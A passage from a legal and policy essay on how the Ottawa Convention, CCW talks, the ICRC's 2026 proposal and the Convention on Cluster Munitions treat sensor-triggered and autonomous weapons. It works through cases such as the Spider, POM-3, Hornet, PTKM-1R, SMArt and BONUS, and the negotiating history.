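The council added that an operator is a weak point, because a field that depends on one soldier stops working if that soldier dies or loses the radio link. America's senior officers told Congress that Spider without the override would not cope with battlefield conditions and electronic countermeasures. As safeguards, munitions in the autonomous mode would self-destruct after four hours in the design the council examined, and a later Pentagon report said the operator could take back control at any time.

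None of this affects the result under Article 2, because with the override on, a person's contact with a wire makes Spider explode. It is less clear whether Spider would also be illegal with the override installed but switched off. The council's study is inconsistent on this point, saying in one place that engaging the switch would break the convention's rules and in another that including the switch would. Human Rights Watch (2006) took the stricter view that the feature itself turned Spider into an anti-personnel mine.

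That view is reasonable for a treaty that defines mines by their design and bans stockpiles, but it fits awkwardly with the tolerance for Claymores. The standard M18A1 Claymore came with an electrical firing system and a tripwire fuze, so it also had a victim-activated mode. The army's newer M18A1E1 uses neither trigger and fires only on command. One difference from Spider is that the Claymore's tripwire fuze is a separate object, which a government can destroy or leave out of the box. Spider's two modes shared the same hardware, so an inspector who opened one would probably have learned little about which mode its software permitted.

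The National Research Council advised the Pentagon to write two versions of the software, one with the override and one without, and let the president choose. Congress acted first, at the end of 2005, by requiring the army to report on the possible indiscriminate effects of new mine systems before deciding on production. In August 2006 Senators Leahy and Specter introduced a bill to stop the government from buying victim-activated weapons. According to The American Prospect's *Along Came Spider* (2006), the bill covered weapons that could also work with an operator. It would therefore have settled the question of the dormant switch, which the Ottawa Convention leaves open.

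The US Army gave up the override by 2008. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, recorded the change in its entry on the system for that fiscal year, *Spider XM7 Network Command Munition*. The convention didn't bind the United States, so pressure from Congress probably mattered more than the treaty.

Removing the override made Spider harder to use in combat, though the test results suggest the loss was bearable. One control station handled up to 63 munitions with six small grenade launchers each, or up to 378 grenades. The 2009 edition of *Spider XM7 Network Command Munition* found that the loss of the autonomous mode and the system's complexity reduced a military unit's ability to control the munition field and fight with it. By then the army had sent 66 partial systems to three combat brigades. A year later DOT&E judged Spider effective and lethal when operators and observers communicated well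 and had clear rules for opening fire, but still called it unsuitable for service because it was hard to keep running. DOT&E reported that Spider reached initial operational capability, a formal milestone for entering service, in June 2011, with an operator in control of every engagement.

The army has since described Spider as distinct from a landmine. C4ISRNET's *New Spider munition upgrades keep humans in the loop* (2018) accepted this description provided that a human stays in the loop and someone collects the munitions afterwards, though Article 2 contains only the first of these conditions.

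Finland took a similar approach while it was still a member of the convention. Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *The Ottawa Treaty on Landmines* describes a Finnish plan for a mine that jumps into the air and fires projectiles down at its targets when an operator with a direct view of the area sets it off. It resembles an old-fashioned bounding mine in most respects, but it falls outside Article 2 because an operator triggers it. The blog objects that an operator often can't tell whether the people approaching are enemies, especially in wars where fighters dress as civilians. This is a fair criticism of the activation test, but it applies equally to a soldier with a rifle, and other rules of humanitarian law govern the decision to fire.

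### A mine that recognises footsteps

Russia's POM-3 is much more sophisticated than any mine the negotiators discussed in detail. A rocket scatters it, a parachute sets it upright, and a seismic sensor goes into the ground. *Russian POM-3 anti-personnel landmines documented in Ukraine* (Mick F. and Jenzen-Jones, 2022) explains that the mine compares nearby vibrations with a stored catalogue of seismic signatures. If the vibrations match human footsteps and are growing stronger, meaning the person is approaching, a small charge throws the warhead 1 to 1.5 metres into the air, where it explodes. It can wound people 8 to 13 metres away, depending on their protective equipment.

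In the language of current debates, the POM-3 mine holds a target profile and identifies, selects and engages a person on its own. Article 2 uses none of those terms but covers the mine because soldiers place it on the ground from a distance, a person's proximity sets it off, and it kills. The POM-3 also disarms itself after a period that its users can vary, but Article 2 still covers it.

Better recognition wouldn't exempt the POM-3 from the ban either. *New Russian land mine poses special risk in Ukraine* (2022) says that the sensor can effectively tell humans from animals, but this only makes it clearer that the mine is meant for use against people. Its promoters have also claimed that it uses artificial intelligence to recognise friendly soldiers. Mick F. and Jenzen-Jones found no independent evidence for that, and considered it implausible that the known sensors could tell soldiers from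 civilians. Even if a later model could, it would still be banned, because the negotiators in Oslo refused to exempt mines that harm only combatants.

The definition therefore still works for weapons on the ground, at least as a legal text. It has had less effect on how the POM-3 is used, because Russia never joined the convention. Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine* (2022) noted the rare case of a state outside the convention using anti-personnel mines on the territory of a member.

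### The same sensor in the air

An unmanned aircraft that recognises people with a camera and dives on them would meet two of the three conditions in Article 2. It explodes because it has detected a person, and it kills. But it isn't placed under, on or near the ground, so it isn't a mine, and the convention doesn't stop its members from building it. The convention would ban a future mine that used the same recognition software.

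The placement condition made sense for the problem the treaty addressed in 1997. Hidden mines can kill a farmer decades later, while an aircraft that circles until its battery runs out leaves much less behind, unless it crashes without exploding. The ICRC suggests surveillance combined with first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through a video link, as an alternative that poses less residual risk than mines. If a manufacturer replaced the pilot with software, the drone would no longer have a person setting it off, which is the condition that keeps a Claymore lawful, but the Ottawa Convention would still not apply to it.

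Separating the sensor from the explosive has a similar effect. The National Research Council recommended developing fields of sensors that warn an operator, who can then call in artillery. If a computer called in the artillery instead, anyone who walked into the field would in effect set off the shells. On a literal reading of the Convention, the shells would not be mines, because an army fires them rather than laying them.

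A drone that lands on a roof and waits is harder to classify. A roof is an "other surface area", and if the drone explodes where it sits when someone walks past, it works much like a mine. If it takes off again and chases the person, its maker could argue that it is an aircraft rather than a mine.

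## Person or vehicle: drawing the line by target

Anti-vehicle mines operate as independently as anti-personnel mines. Soldiers bury one and leave, and whatever drives over it sets it off. The Ottawa Convention's definition of a mine covers munitions set off by "a person or a vehicle", but the treaty bans only anti-personnel mines.

### Why the ban leaves out vehicle mines

The ICRC distinguishes vehicle mines partly by the greater pressure they need to explode. The American M15 needs 158 to 338 kilograms to set it off, according to the U.S. Army's *FM 20-32 Mine Countermine Operations*, so a person can usually walk across one unharmed. The campaign for a ban was mainly about people on foot, who should be at much less risk from such a mine.

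Military value probably mattered at least as much. Armies use anti-vehicle mines to slow tanks, and in later talks several governments refused even to accept binding rules on timers for them. A treaty that also banned these mines would probably have attracted far fewer than 122 signatures in 1997.

The exclusion does little to protect people in vehicles. The British NGO Article 36, in *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons* (2012), called the weight that triggers these mines a "very poor proxy for military status". A loaded bus, for example, is heavier than an army jeep. Article 36 found the worst harm on and around roads, where the fear of mines also keeps traffic away.

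### The sentence on anti-handling devices

Armies fit anti-handling devices to vehicle mines to stop enemy soldiers from lifting the mines. Because such a device can kill a person who touches the mine, Article 2 specifies that a mine designed for a vehicle "as opposed to a person" does not count as anti-personnel "as a result of being so equipped".

The exemption is narrower than it first looks. Amended Protocol II, as quoted by Maslen and Herby, defines an anti-handling device as one that activates when someone tries to tamper with the mine. The Ottawa Convention adds the words "or otherwise intentionally disturb". Brazil argued in 2002 that the convention bans any mine whose anti-handling device can be set off unintentionally. Its statement appears in the ICRC's *"Anti-vehicle" mines with sensitive fuses* (2006), a collection of governments' positions.

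The exemption also does not cover the mine's main fuze. American Volcano anti-tank mines, which soldiers scatter from trucks or helicopters, have no anti-handling device. But according to the Army's manual, they are highly sensitive to movement once armed, and trying to remove one will probably set it off. A convention member that owned such mines could not rely on the exemption and would have to argue that the fuze itself was designed for vehicles.

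### Banned by effect or allowed by design

Soldiers can also fit the M15 with a tilt rod, which stands up from the mine and fires it when pushed over by a force of as little as 1.7 kilograms. The mine still holds 9.9 kilograms of explosive, but now a person walking through long grass could set it off. Tripwires, break wires and low-pressure fuzes on vehicle mines cause the same problem.

Members of the convention disagree about whether it bans such mines. By 2007, 30 had taken a clear position, and 24 of those thought it did, according to the ICRC's *Statement on Article 2*. These included Australia, Austria, Brazil, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and South Africa. The ICRC and the ICBL agreed with them. Human Rights Watch's *Mines with Sensitive Fuzes and Sensitive Antihandling Devices* (2006) lists Denmark, France, Japan and the United Kingdom on the other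 side. The Czech Republic defended sensitive fuzes in 2004 but had joined the majority by 2007.

Norway argued that the negotiators had settled the matter when they dropped the word "primarily". New Zealand warned that a narrower reading would let governments lay very sensitive vehicle mines and defend them as designed for vehicles. The ICRC thought it absurd to forbid killing a person with a small mine but allow it with a large one. The American M15 anti-tank mine holds nearly 350 times as much explosive as the M14 anti-personnel mine, which contains 28.4 grams.

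The United Kingdom agreed that the convention bans a mine if it is designed even partly to explode on contact with a person, and it considered tilt rods, tripwires and break wires unacceptable on anti-tank mines. But it refused to read "designed to" as "capable of", because a person might set off almost any munition in some rare circumstance. It also said nobody had shown that sensitive fuzes caused a significant humanitarian problem. France argued that defining a weapon by its effects instead of its design was contrary to international law.

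The ICRC replied that if a person can easily set off a mine, that is a result of its design, whatever the maker intended and however the mine is labelled. This is the better reading for a tilt rod, since an engineer chose a fuze that fires at 1.7 kilograms. It also partly answers the British worry about freak accidents, because the ICRC's test covers only mines that a person would "easily" set off or, in its later wording, would be "likely" to set off.

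The remaining question is how much risk of a person setting off a vehicle mine is acceptable. Canada wanted pressure fuzes on vehicle mines to require at least 150 kilograms, and Zambia wrote the same figure into its law. The American M21 would fail this test even without its tilt rod because its fuze fires at 130.5 kilograms, though few people weigh that much.

Governments differed less in practice than in their legal arguments. Sweden, which preferred to discuss the matter in the CCW, had already told its army in 2001 to remove the tripwires from two types of vehicle mine before taking them out of storage. Hungary withdrew 400,000 mines with tilt rods from service. Slovenia took the strict legal view but owned 8,228 mines with both a pressure fuze and a tilt rod. It said soldiers attached the rod only in exceptional cases, when they expected tanks. As with the Claymore, the danger to a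 passer-by depended on which fuze the soldiers used.

### The CCW talks on vehicle mines

Several governments that opposed the strict reading wanted the CCW to deal with sensitive fuzes. In 2001, the United States and Denmark had started an effort in the CCW to restrict vehicle mines, which it calls "mines other than anti-personnel mines". By late 2005 they had 29 co-sponsors, according to Boese's *Anti-Vehicle Mines Proposal Falters*. They proposed requiring any vehicle mine outside a marked area to be detectable and able to self-destruct and self-deactivate.

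The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report on the Work in 2006 on Mines Other Than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2006), from an earlier group than the one now discussing autonomous weapons, contains the last draft. It dealt with three features of the mines:

- **Detectability:** a mine had to give a metal detector at least the signal of eight grams of iron buried five centimetres deep.
- **Active life:** mines had to meet Amended Protocol II's failure rates for anti-personnel mines, but had 45 days instead of 30 to self-destruct.
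- **Fuzes:** voluntary guidance advised against tripwires and break wires, and against tilt rods if a person could set them off.

The guidance on fuzes was unusual in favouring mines that process more information. It recommended that infrared and seismic sensors match what they detect to the signature of the intended target, preferably or necessarily in combination with other sensors. The experts considered a mine that could recognise a truck better than one that reacted to any disturbance. The draft also brought back the word "primarily" in its definitions, so it would not have settled the Ottawa dispute.

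Russia and China blocked the start of formal negotiations in November 2005. Boese reports that Russia doubted that vehicle mines endangered civilians, while China said that timers and detectable parts were too difficult and expensive. Reliable casualty figures were hard to find, and supporters relied more on the argument that suspected mines kept aid convoys, clearance teams and returning refugees off the roads. The sponsors had already agreed to allow undetectable mines inside marked areas, but this did not win over either country.

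The coordinator of the 2006 talks then offered three versions of the rules on detectability and active life: binding on all states, binding only on states that opted in, or advisory. Some delegations would accept only the advisory version because they thought binding rules would weaken their defences for a marginal humanitarian gain. Others disliked a treaty whose members would have different obligations.

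None of the three versions won consensus at the CCW's review conference that November. According to *WILPF report from the 2006 Review Conference* (Fihn and Harrison, 2006), Germany urged delegates to negotiate a binding treaty, but the United States, which had championed the proposal, now opposed even further discussion because there was no consensus. Russia supported the Americans. Pakistan maintained that vehicle mines were legitimate defensive weapons and that the few known casualties came from civil wars. The conference agreed only to set aside two days for the subject in 2007.

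Denmark, the United States and 18 other countries instead declared that they would follow the proposed limits outside marked areas. These declarations committed the governments most willing to change, but not Russia, China or Pakistan. The following year the ICRC concluded that the CCW would not resolve the matter in the foreseeable future, and invited the governments that had preferred the CCW to return to the question under the Ottawa Convention.

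### How a top-attack mine works

The American M93 Hornet resembles the kind of mine that the CCW's guidance on sensors favoured. It weighs about 16 kilograms and attacks a tank through the roof, where the armour is thin. The Army's manual and FAS's *M93 Hornet* describe how it works:

1. A soldier places the mine near a route and sets a self-destruct time of between 4 hours and 30 days. A switch can restrict the mine to heavy tracked vehicles. The soldier then arms it by hand or by radio.
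2. Acoustic and seismic sensors pick up a moving vehicle, track it and classify it from its noise and vibration.
3. If the vehicle qualifies and comes within about 100 metres, the mine launches a small submunition on a path over it.
4. The submunition looks for the vehicle with an infrared sensor. If it finds one, it fires an explosively formed penetrator, a slug of metal that the explosion shapes and drives down through the roof.

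FAS describes the Hornet as "fully autonomous from final arming to target engagement". Senft, in *Russian PTKM-1R Top-attack Anti-vehicle Mine Documented in Ukraine (2022)*, says instead that a human operator had to confirm each shot by remote control. The Army's manual is better evidence, and it contradicts Senft's claim. According to the manual, the remote control can arm the mine, reset its timer or destroy it, and radio jamming does not affect the mine's ability to engage targets. A mine that needed permission by radio could not fire while an enemy jammed the signal.

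In September 1997 testers fired six Hornets at moving T-72 tanks. Three hit, but only one did substantial damage. One of the others fired at a tank far out of range and another fired in the wrong direction, both in gusty wind. The Army had planned to buy 15,259 Hornets, but Senft puts total production at 441.

Russia's PTKM-1R works in much the same way. It detects a vehicle at up to 100 metres, compares its sound and vibration with an internal database, and launches a warhead when the vehicle is within 50 metres. The warhead rises to about 30 metres and scans the ground with infrared and radar. The mine self-destructs after one to ten days. Senft reports that images from Ukraine in 2022 indicated its first known use in war.

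Sources disagree about which vehicles the PTKM-1R attacks. *PTKM-1R*, a product page from the Russian arms exporter Rosoboronexport, says that the weapon selects only armoured vehicles that match set levels of noise and ground vibration. Fenix Insight's *PTKM-1R* says that it also attacks unarmoured vehicles. If that is right, civilian lorries may be at risk too.

The United States has returned to the idea. *XM204 terrain-shaping munition achieves Urgent Materiel Release* (Chambers, 2026) reports that the Army first issued the XM204 to a regiment based in Germany on 4 December 2025. This launcher holds several submunitions, each with its own sensors, and has a self-destruct timer.

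The Ottawa Convention does not ban an antivehicle mine if a person on foot will not set it off. Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices* found too little data to tell whether some acoustic, infrared and seismic sensors might react to a person by accident. Sensors that better distinguish people from vehicles would reduce that risk and place the mine more clearly outside the ban under either reading of Article 2.

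The PTKM-1R and the POM-3 use similar technology, but the convention covers only the POM-3, because it responds to footsteps while the PTKM-1R responds to vehicles. A mine's degree of autonomy does not affect whether the convention covers it.

Article 36 warned in 2012 that if governments accept vehicle mines in places civilians can enter, the same reasoning would allow armed machines to move around and strike military and civilian vehicles at random. A commander would have to judge the expected harm proportionate, but no one would have to approve each attack.

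### The Red Cross proposal of August 2026

The ICRC also wants future rules on autonomous weapons to distinguish between people and objects. In 2021 it called for a ban on systems that target human beings, as Article 36 reported at the time. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes treaty language that would prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and those whose target profile otherwise represents a person.

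The first phrase nearly matches the Ottawa definition, but the proposal drops the requirement that the weapon be placed on or near the ground. It would therefore cover a drone that recognises people and dives on them, which the Ottawa Convention does not. It also applies to weapons "designed or used" in this way, so a government could not defend an attack on people by pointing to the maker's purpose. But the old argument about design could restart if a weapon built to attack trucks sometimes fires at pedestrians.

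A second provision would restrict all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Civilian objects can become lawful targets because of how an army uses them, and stop being lawful targets when that use ends. The ICRC's example is a bus that carries troops in the morning but returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to change status. Earlier versions of the GGE's text contained this restriction, and the ICRC asked for it to be put back.

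The ICRC gives three main reasons for the ban on targeting people. It struggles to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians as well as wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers. Police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify them.

One objection is that international humanitarian law generally allows an army to attack enemy soldiers unless they are wounded, surrendering or otherwise out of the fight, so the proposal would forbid machines from making attacks that a rifleman may lawfully make. At a trench line that civilians left long ago, the ban might mostly protect the attackers. By 2021, the United States had pushed for compliance with the existing laws of war, according to Defense One (2021).

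The best answer is that a soldier can stop being a lawful target within seconds, by dropping a rifle or falling wounded, and a profile based on shape or heat may not detect the change. This argument depends on the limits of sensors, so it would weaken if machines could reliably recognise surrender, though the concerns about police and armed groups would remain.

The two approaches give different results for several weapons, assuming that future rules count all of them as autonomous.

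| Weapon | Ottawa Convention | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| POM-3, triggered by footsteps | Banned | Banned |
| Drone that recognises and attacks people | Not covered | Banned |
| M15 with a tilt rod | Disputed | Barred, since a person or a civilian car can trigger it |
| M15 with a pressure fuze | Not covered | Barred, since a civilian car can trigger it |
| PTKM-1R limited to tanks | Not covered | Allowed |
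| PTKM-1R that also attacks unarmoured vehicles | Not covered | Barred if it cannot exclude civilian ones |

### People inside vehicles

A tank usually has three or four people in it, and a weapon that destroys it will probably kill some of them. The ICRC's proposal would allow this because the target profile represents the tank. That makes sense if the aim is to reduce mistakes, since a machine can recognise a tank more reliably than it can tell a fighter from a civilian. It is harder to defend if the objection is to machines deciding to kill people at all. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* quotes a joint appeal describing "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" as a moral red line. A tank's crew are also human, and they can try to surrender, which a mine triggered by engine noise would not detect.

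The distinction between people and vehicles is harder to apply to smaller vehicles. The rider accounts for much of a moving motorcycle's shape and heat, so a profile built from images of motorcycles in use arguably represents a person as well as a machine. Fighters sitting in the back of an open pickup raise the same problem. The restriction to objects that are military by nature would exclude most of these cases, because motorcycles and pickups are ordinary civilian vehicles.

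Even an armoured vehicle may not be a lawful target. Some armies build ambulances on the same chassis as their troop carriers, with the same engine and tracks. Humanitarian law protects the ambulance, but a mine that identifies vehicles by noise and vibration may be unable to distinguish it from a troop carrier.

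## Sensors as a ground for exemption: the Convention on Cluster Munitions

The Ottawa Convention bans the POM-3 mine no matter how well its sensor recognises footsteps. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, by contrast, exempts some weapons partly because they act more autonomously. It bans shells and bombs whose submunitions explode wherever they land, but allows a few whose submunitions look for a target themselves and fire only if they find one.

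### Five conditions, all required

The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Article 2(2)(c) then takes out of the definition any munition that meets five conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
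- Each is "designed to detect and engage a single target object".
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

A munition that fails even one of the criteria for exemption counts as a cluster munition, and a member state has eight years to destroy its stock.

The convention bans explosive submunitions weighing four kilograms or less, whatever sensors they carry, except in munitions made only for air defence, which a separate clause excludes. Heavier submunitions must meet the other conditions to be exempt, but the definition doesn't cover those weighing 20 kilograms or more.

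The sensor condition makes autonomy count in a weapon's favour. Suppose a shell holds two five-kilogram submunitions with all the required electronics. The convention bans the shell if they explode on hitting the ground, but not if they pick out a vehicle on the way down. Read literally, the condition might even ban a submunition that a soldier steered onto a tank by video link, because the soldier would be doing the detecting, though the drafters probably weren't thinking of such a weapon.

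Article 2(2)(c) sets these conditions "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". Area effects occur during the attack. According to *Unacceptable Harm*, Borrie's (2009) history of the negotiations, the French Ogre shell scattered 63 submunitions of 244 grams each over 10,000 to 18,000 square metres. Unexploded submunitions cause harm afterwards, sometimes for decades. By May 2007 the charity Handicap International had confirmed at least 13,306 casualties of cluster munitions, almost 98% of them civilians.

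The legal force of this opening phrase is uncertain. Borrie notes an argument that a munition with all five features would still be illegal if it caused the harms the phrase mentions. Campaigners who took part in the talks used this argument to reassure their supporters. But the phrase describes the purpose of the features, and a manufacturer can easily say that it fitted them for that purpose. The more natural reading is that a munition with all five features is exempt, however it performs.

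### From release to firing

Germany's SMArt 155 and the Swedish-French BONUS are artillery shells that carry sensor-fuzed submunitions. A gun crew fires the shells at an area where it expects armoured vehicles, and after that it has no control over what the submunitions hit. *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021), a study for the consultancy Armament Research Services (ARES), describes what happens after firing.

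At a set point in its flight, the shell ejects two submunitions from its base. BONUS does this 800 to 2,200 metres above the target area. The submunitions slow down and begin to spin at a tilt. Each SMArt submunition hangs from a parachute, which is simple but lets the wind push it about. BONUS submunitions have small wings instead. They fall at 45 metres per second and spin 15 times a second, which gives people below less time to react.

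Because the submunition is tilted, its sensors trace a tightening spiral on the ground as it falls. A SMArt submunition searches up to 35,000 square metres. BONUS searches 32,000 square metres (about four and a half football pitches) in less than four seconds.

The sensors compare what they detect with a stored target profile. SMArt uses infrared and millimetre-wave radar. The second version of BONUS combines infrared with a laser that measures an object's shape. It fires only if the heat signature matches and the object is not too high, too low or too wide.

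The submunition fires a metal slug down through the vehicle's roof at more than two kilometres per second. BONUS can do this from up to 200 metres away and pierce more than 130 millimetres of armour. The Hornet mine also fires a slug down through the roof, but the convention doesn't apply to mines like it.

If nothing matches the profile, the submunition should self-destruct. If that fails, its battery runs down and it can no longer fire.

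The American CBU-97 bomb works on a larger scale. It releases ten canisters on parachutes. Near the ground, a rocket motor in each canister spins and lifts it, and the canister throws out four small discs called Skeets, each with its own infrared and laser sensors. One bomb therefore carries 40 searching warheads. A Skeet that finds no target should destroy itself after eight seconds or at a height of about 15 metres. The CBU-105 is the same bomb with a guidance kit.

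### Two exempt shells and two banned weapons

The Israeli-designed M85 is a small submunition that armies fire in artillery shells. It has no sensors and explodes on impact. The version at the centre of the negotiations also had a mechanical back-up meant to destroy it if the main fuze failed.

| Condition | SMArt 155 | BONUS | CBU-97/105 | M85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | Yes, 2 | Yes, 2 | No, 40 | No, dozens per shell |
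| Each over 4 kg | Yes, 6–7 kg | Yes, 6.5 kg | No, 3.4 kg | No, well under 1 kg |
| Designed to detect and engage a single target object | Yes | Yes | Yes, on Jenzen-Jones's assessment | No, explodes on impact |
| Electronic self-destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, mechanical |
| Electronic self-deactivation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result | Exempt | Exempt | Banned | Banned |

The M85 fails every test, but the American bomb comes much closer to passing. A canister dropped on its own would carry only four Skeets and would fail only because each Skeet is about 600 grams too light. Jenzen-Jones concludes that a canister with slightly heavier Skeets would be lawful.

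Whether the convention bans a weapon can depend on how many submunitions it carries. Russia's SPBE-D submunition weighs 17.3 kilograms and uses infrared sensors to search for armoured vehicles. An aircraft bomb that carries fifteen of them is a banned cluster munition. A rocket that carries five would be exempt on Jenzen-Jones's reading, although the sensors and warheads are the same.

The convention also does not take into account how accurately the shell or bomb itself reaches its aim point. The CBU-105 is the most precise of the five weapons in the ARES study, with a guidance kit that typically brings it within about 26 metres of its aim point. The convention still bans it for members but allows the unguided SMArt and BONUS shells.

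It is debatable whether a Skeet engages only a "single target object". Its sensors search for one vehicle, but the warhead also fires 16 smaller slugs around the main one to hit people and unarmoured vehicles nearby. The answer doesn't affect the CBU-105, which fails to qualify for the exemption on other grounds, but it would matter for a heavier warhead of the same type.

### From "unacceptable harm" to three blank spaces

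The Oslo process began in February 2007, when 46 governments agreed to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". The phrase suited almost everybody because campaigners could say that all cluster munitions caused such harm, while governments with large stocks could say that only the older ones did.

About 15 states, mostly military allies of the United States, hoped for a treaty that would divide cluster munitions into good and bad types. The United Kingdom had started to call the ones it was prepared to give up "dumb cluster munitions", and it wanted to keep its M85s because they had a self-destruct mechanism. Germany proposed a CCW protocol that would have allowed accurate cluster munitions with a failure rate of up to 1% for another ten years, while armies replaced them with sensor-fuzed weapons.

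The Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups, wanted the treaty to define cluster munitions broadly, ban them all, and make any government that wanted to keep a weapon justify keeping it. The first draft text, discussed in Lima in May 2007, partly followed this approach. It already excluded some weapons with sensor-fuzed submunitions, but it used the term "prohibited cluster munition", which suggested that other kinds would remain legal.

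The next draft, for a conference in Vienna that December, no longer prohibited only a subset of cluster munitions. It banned every munition designed to release explosive submunitions, and followed this with the words "It does not mean the following" and three lettered lines of dots. A government that wanted an exemption had to persuade the others to fill in a line. Borrie (2012), in *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08*, argues that this "define-and-ban" structure helped governments converge on a ban.

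The ICRC had called for an end to "inaccurate and unreliable" cluster munitions. In Vienna, Britain, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland tried to use this wording to their advantage by suggesting accuracy and reliability as tests for which cluster munitions they could keep. The ICRC answered that it had been describing what was wrong with nearly all existing cluster munitions, and had not meant to set criteria for exemptions.

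### How often the M85 failed in Lebanon

The governments that wanted to rely on failure rates had a more serious problem. Manufacturers and armies claimed that about 1% of M85s with self-destruct mechanisms failed to explode. This claim could be checked because Israel had fired these submunitions into southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006.

Grethe Østern of Norwegian People's Aid, a group that clears mines and other explosives, came up with the study. The UN office in charge of clearance in southern Lebanon agreed to assign her organisation sites known to contain unexploded M85s of this type. Østern worked with Colin King, a former British Army explosives expert, and Ove Dullum, a scientist at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. They compared the failures they found in Lebanon with the results of the Norwegian government's tests.

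Dullum presented an early result at an ICRC meeting in Montreux in April 2007. He thought it quite probable that more than 5% had failed, which clearly conflicted with the Norwegian tests. When someone asked why armies didn't test submunitions in more realistic conditions, he replied that doing so regularly would leave Norway with a big unexploded ordnance problem. Participants also pressed a Swiss official on why Switzerland trusted its own M85s. According to Borrie, the official eventually answered that they had been assembled in Switzerland.

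The full study, *M85: An Analysis of Reliability*, came out at the Vienna conference. It put the submunition's failure rate in Lebanon at about 10%, compared with the 1% that supporters claimed. The study concluded that self-destruct mechanisms may lower failure rates but cannot guarantee an acceptable result. It also rejected the idea that some duds are harmless, since clearance teams and residents have to treat all of them as dangerous.

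The study covered one model, the M85, in one war, so it couldn't establish a failure rate for all submunitions with self-destruct mechanisms. It was influential because Norway and the United Kingdom had treated the M85 as the best of its kind. If the M85 did so badly in combat, governments had little reason to accept test results for other models. Borrie thinks the study effectively settled who had to prove what, and that no other study had more immediate impact on the process.

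Article 2(2)(c) requires each submunition to have an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature, but it doesn't say how reliably they must work. Amended Protocol II, by contrast, sets failure rates for scattered mines. The convention probably omits them because officials can measure reliability only by firing large numbers of submunitions, whereas they can count and weigh submunitions in a warehouse.

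### Who wanted which numbers

The United Kingdom and Switzerland continued to defend submunitions with self-destruct mechanisms at the next conference, in Wellington in February 2008, but few delegations were still receptive. The United Kingdom also wanted to keep its M73 submunitions, which helicopters fire in rockets, so it proposed an exemption for "direct fire" weapons. It was unclear why a rocket's flat path would make its submunitions safer for civilians.

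Sensor-fuzed weapons had much wider support. Many armies thought SMArt and BONUS could replace the weapons they were about to lose, because a few submunitions that find tanks can do the work of hundreds that land at random. Norway surprised the strictest delegations by saying it had never wanted to ban every weapon with submunitions. Norway and France both wanted to keep BONUS legal, and Jenzen-Jones lists both as countries that stock it.

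The final negotiations opened in Dublin on 19 May 2008. Don MacKay, New Zealand's disarmament ambassador, led the talks on the definition. He asked governments that wanted an exemption to explain its effects on civilians, and had King assess their technical claims. Shortly before the conference, he said he would also ask delegations that opposed all exemptions whether they could point to any problems a particular weapon had caused.

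MacKay's questions helped the case for the European sensor-fuzed shells, SMArt and BONUS, because nobody had fired them in combat and so nobody could produce a study of their failures in the field. The case for exempting the M85 failed because of evidence from a war.

In the first week, Norway proposed to exempt munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition could engage a point target and had electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. MacKay's text was nearly the same. It required munitions to meet all four of its conditions, so a self-destruct mechanism alone would not exempt the M85. On 21 May the British prime minister's office announced that Gordon Brown had asked the Ministry of Defence to reassess its remaining cluster munitions, which suggested that Britain would give way.

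The weight limits came from Dullum, who had raised the idea in Wellington as a simple way to close loopholes. French officers saw that an upper limit would also help France keep Apache, a missile that attacks runways with submunitions, by putting it outside the definition. Norway proposed upper and lower limits in Dublin. MacKay left them out of his text because some delegations seemed confused about their purpose, so Norway brought them back in the second week with a written explanation.

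Some of the Cluster Munition Coalition's own campaigners, who had been lobbying under the slogan "NO exceptions, NO delays and NO loopholes", were furious about the emerging deal. The Coalition's negotiators thought it was better than they had hoped, since it would ban practically every weapon with submunitions that the participating states had in service. One of them, Richard Moyes, had argued that the defining feature of a cluster munition is that it spreads explosive force across an area, and on that view a shell like SMArt isn't a cluster munition.

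### The debate on 26 May

Delegations discussed MacKay's text in open session at the start of the second week. The *Summary Record of Eleventh Session of the Committee of the Whole* (Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008) lists more than a dozen that wanted to delete paragraph (c) or would have preferred to do without it, including Costa Rica, Mexico, Zambia, Honduras and Austria. Most were willing to keep negotiating. Jamaica said it was not convinced that any cluster munition caused "acceptable" harm.

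Spain called the limit on the number of submunitions arbitrary and complained that the text favoured one technology over others. Argentina and Venezuela had similar concerns. Spain had an interest in the outcome, since the draft would ban its own MAT-120, a cluster munition with an electronic fail-safe mechanism. Spanish delegates later led a last, unsuccessful attempt to exempt submunitions with electronic fuzes. But Spain's objection to the number was fair, because nobody in the debate explained why the limit should be ten rather than five or fifteen.

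Slovakia also objected to the number, and to the word "electronic", which it thought too selective. Finland doubted that limits on number and weight would suit future weapons. Switzerland said the paragraph must not undermine the aim of banning cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm, but was willing to proceed with the proposed text.

Other governments asked for proof. Laos, which has lived with unexploded American submunitions since the 1970s, wanted more specific evidence that exempt weapons would not cause unacceptable harm, and the Democratic Republic of Congo made a similar request. Venezuela was concerned that a munition that met every condition might still be indiscriminate, and saw no evidence to the contrary. Austria pointed out that the conference was writing abstract criteria for future weapons whose effects nobody knew. It wanted the text to refer to effects and governments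 to report on new weapons.

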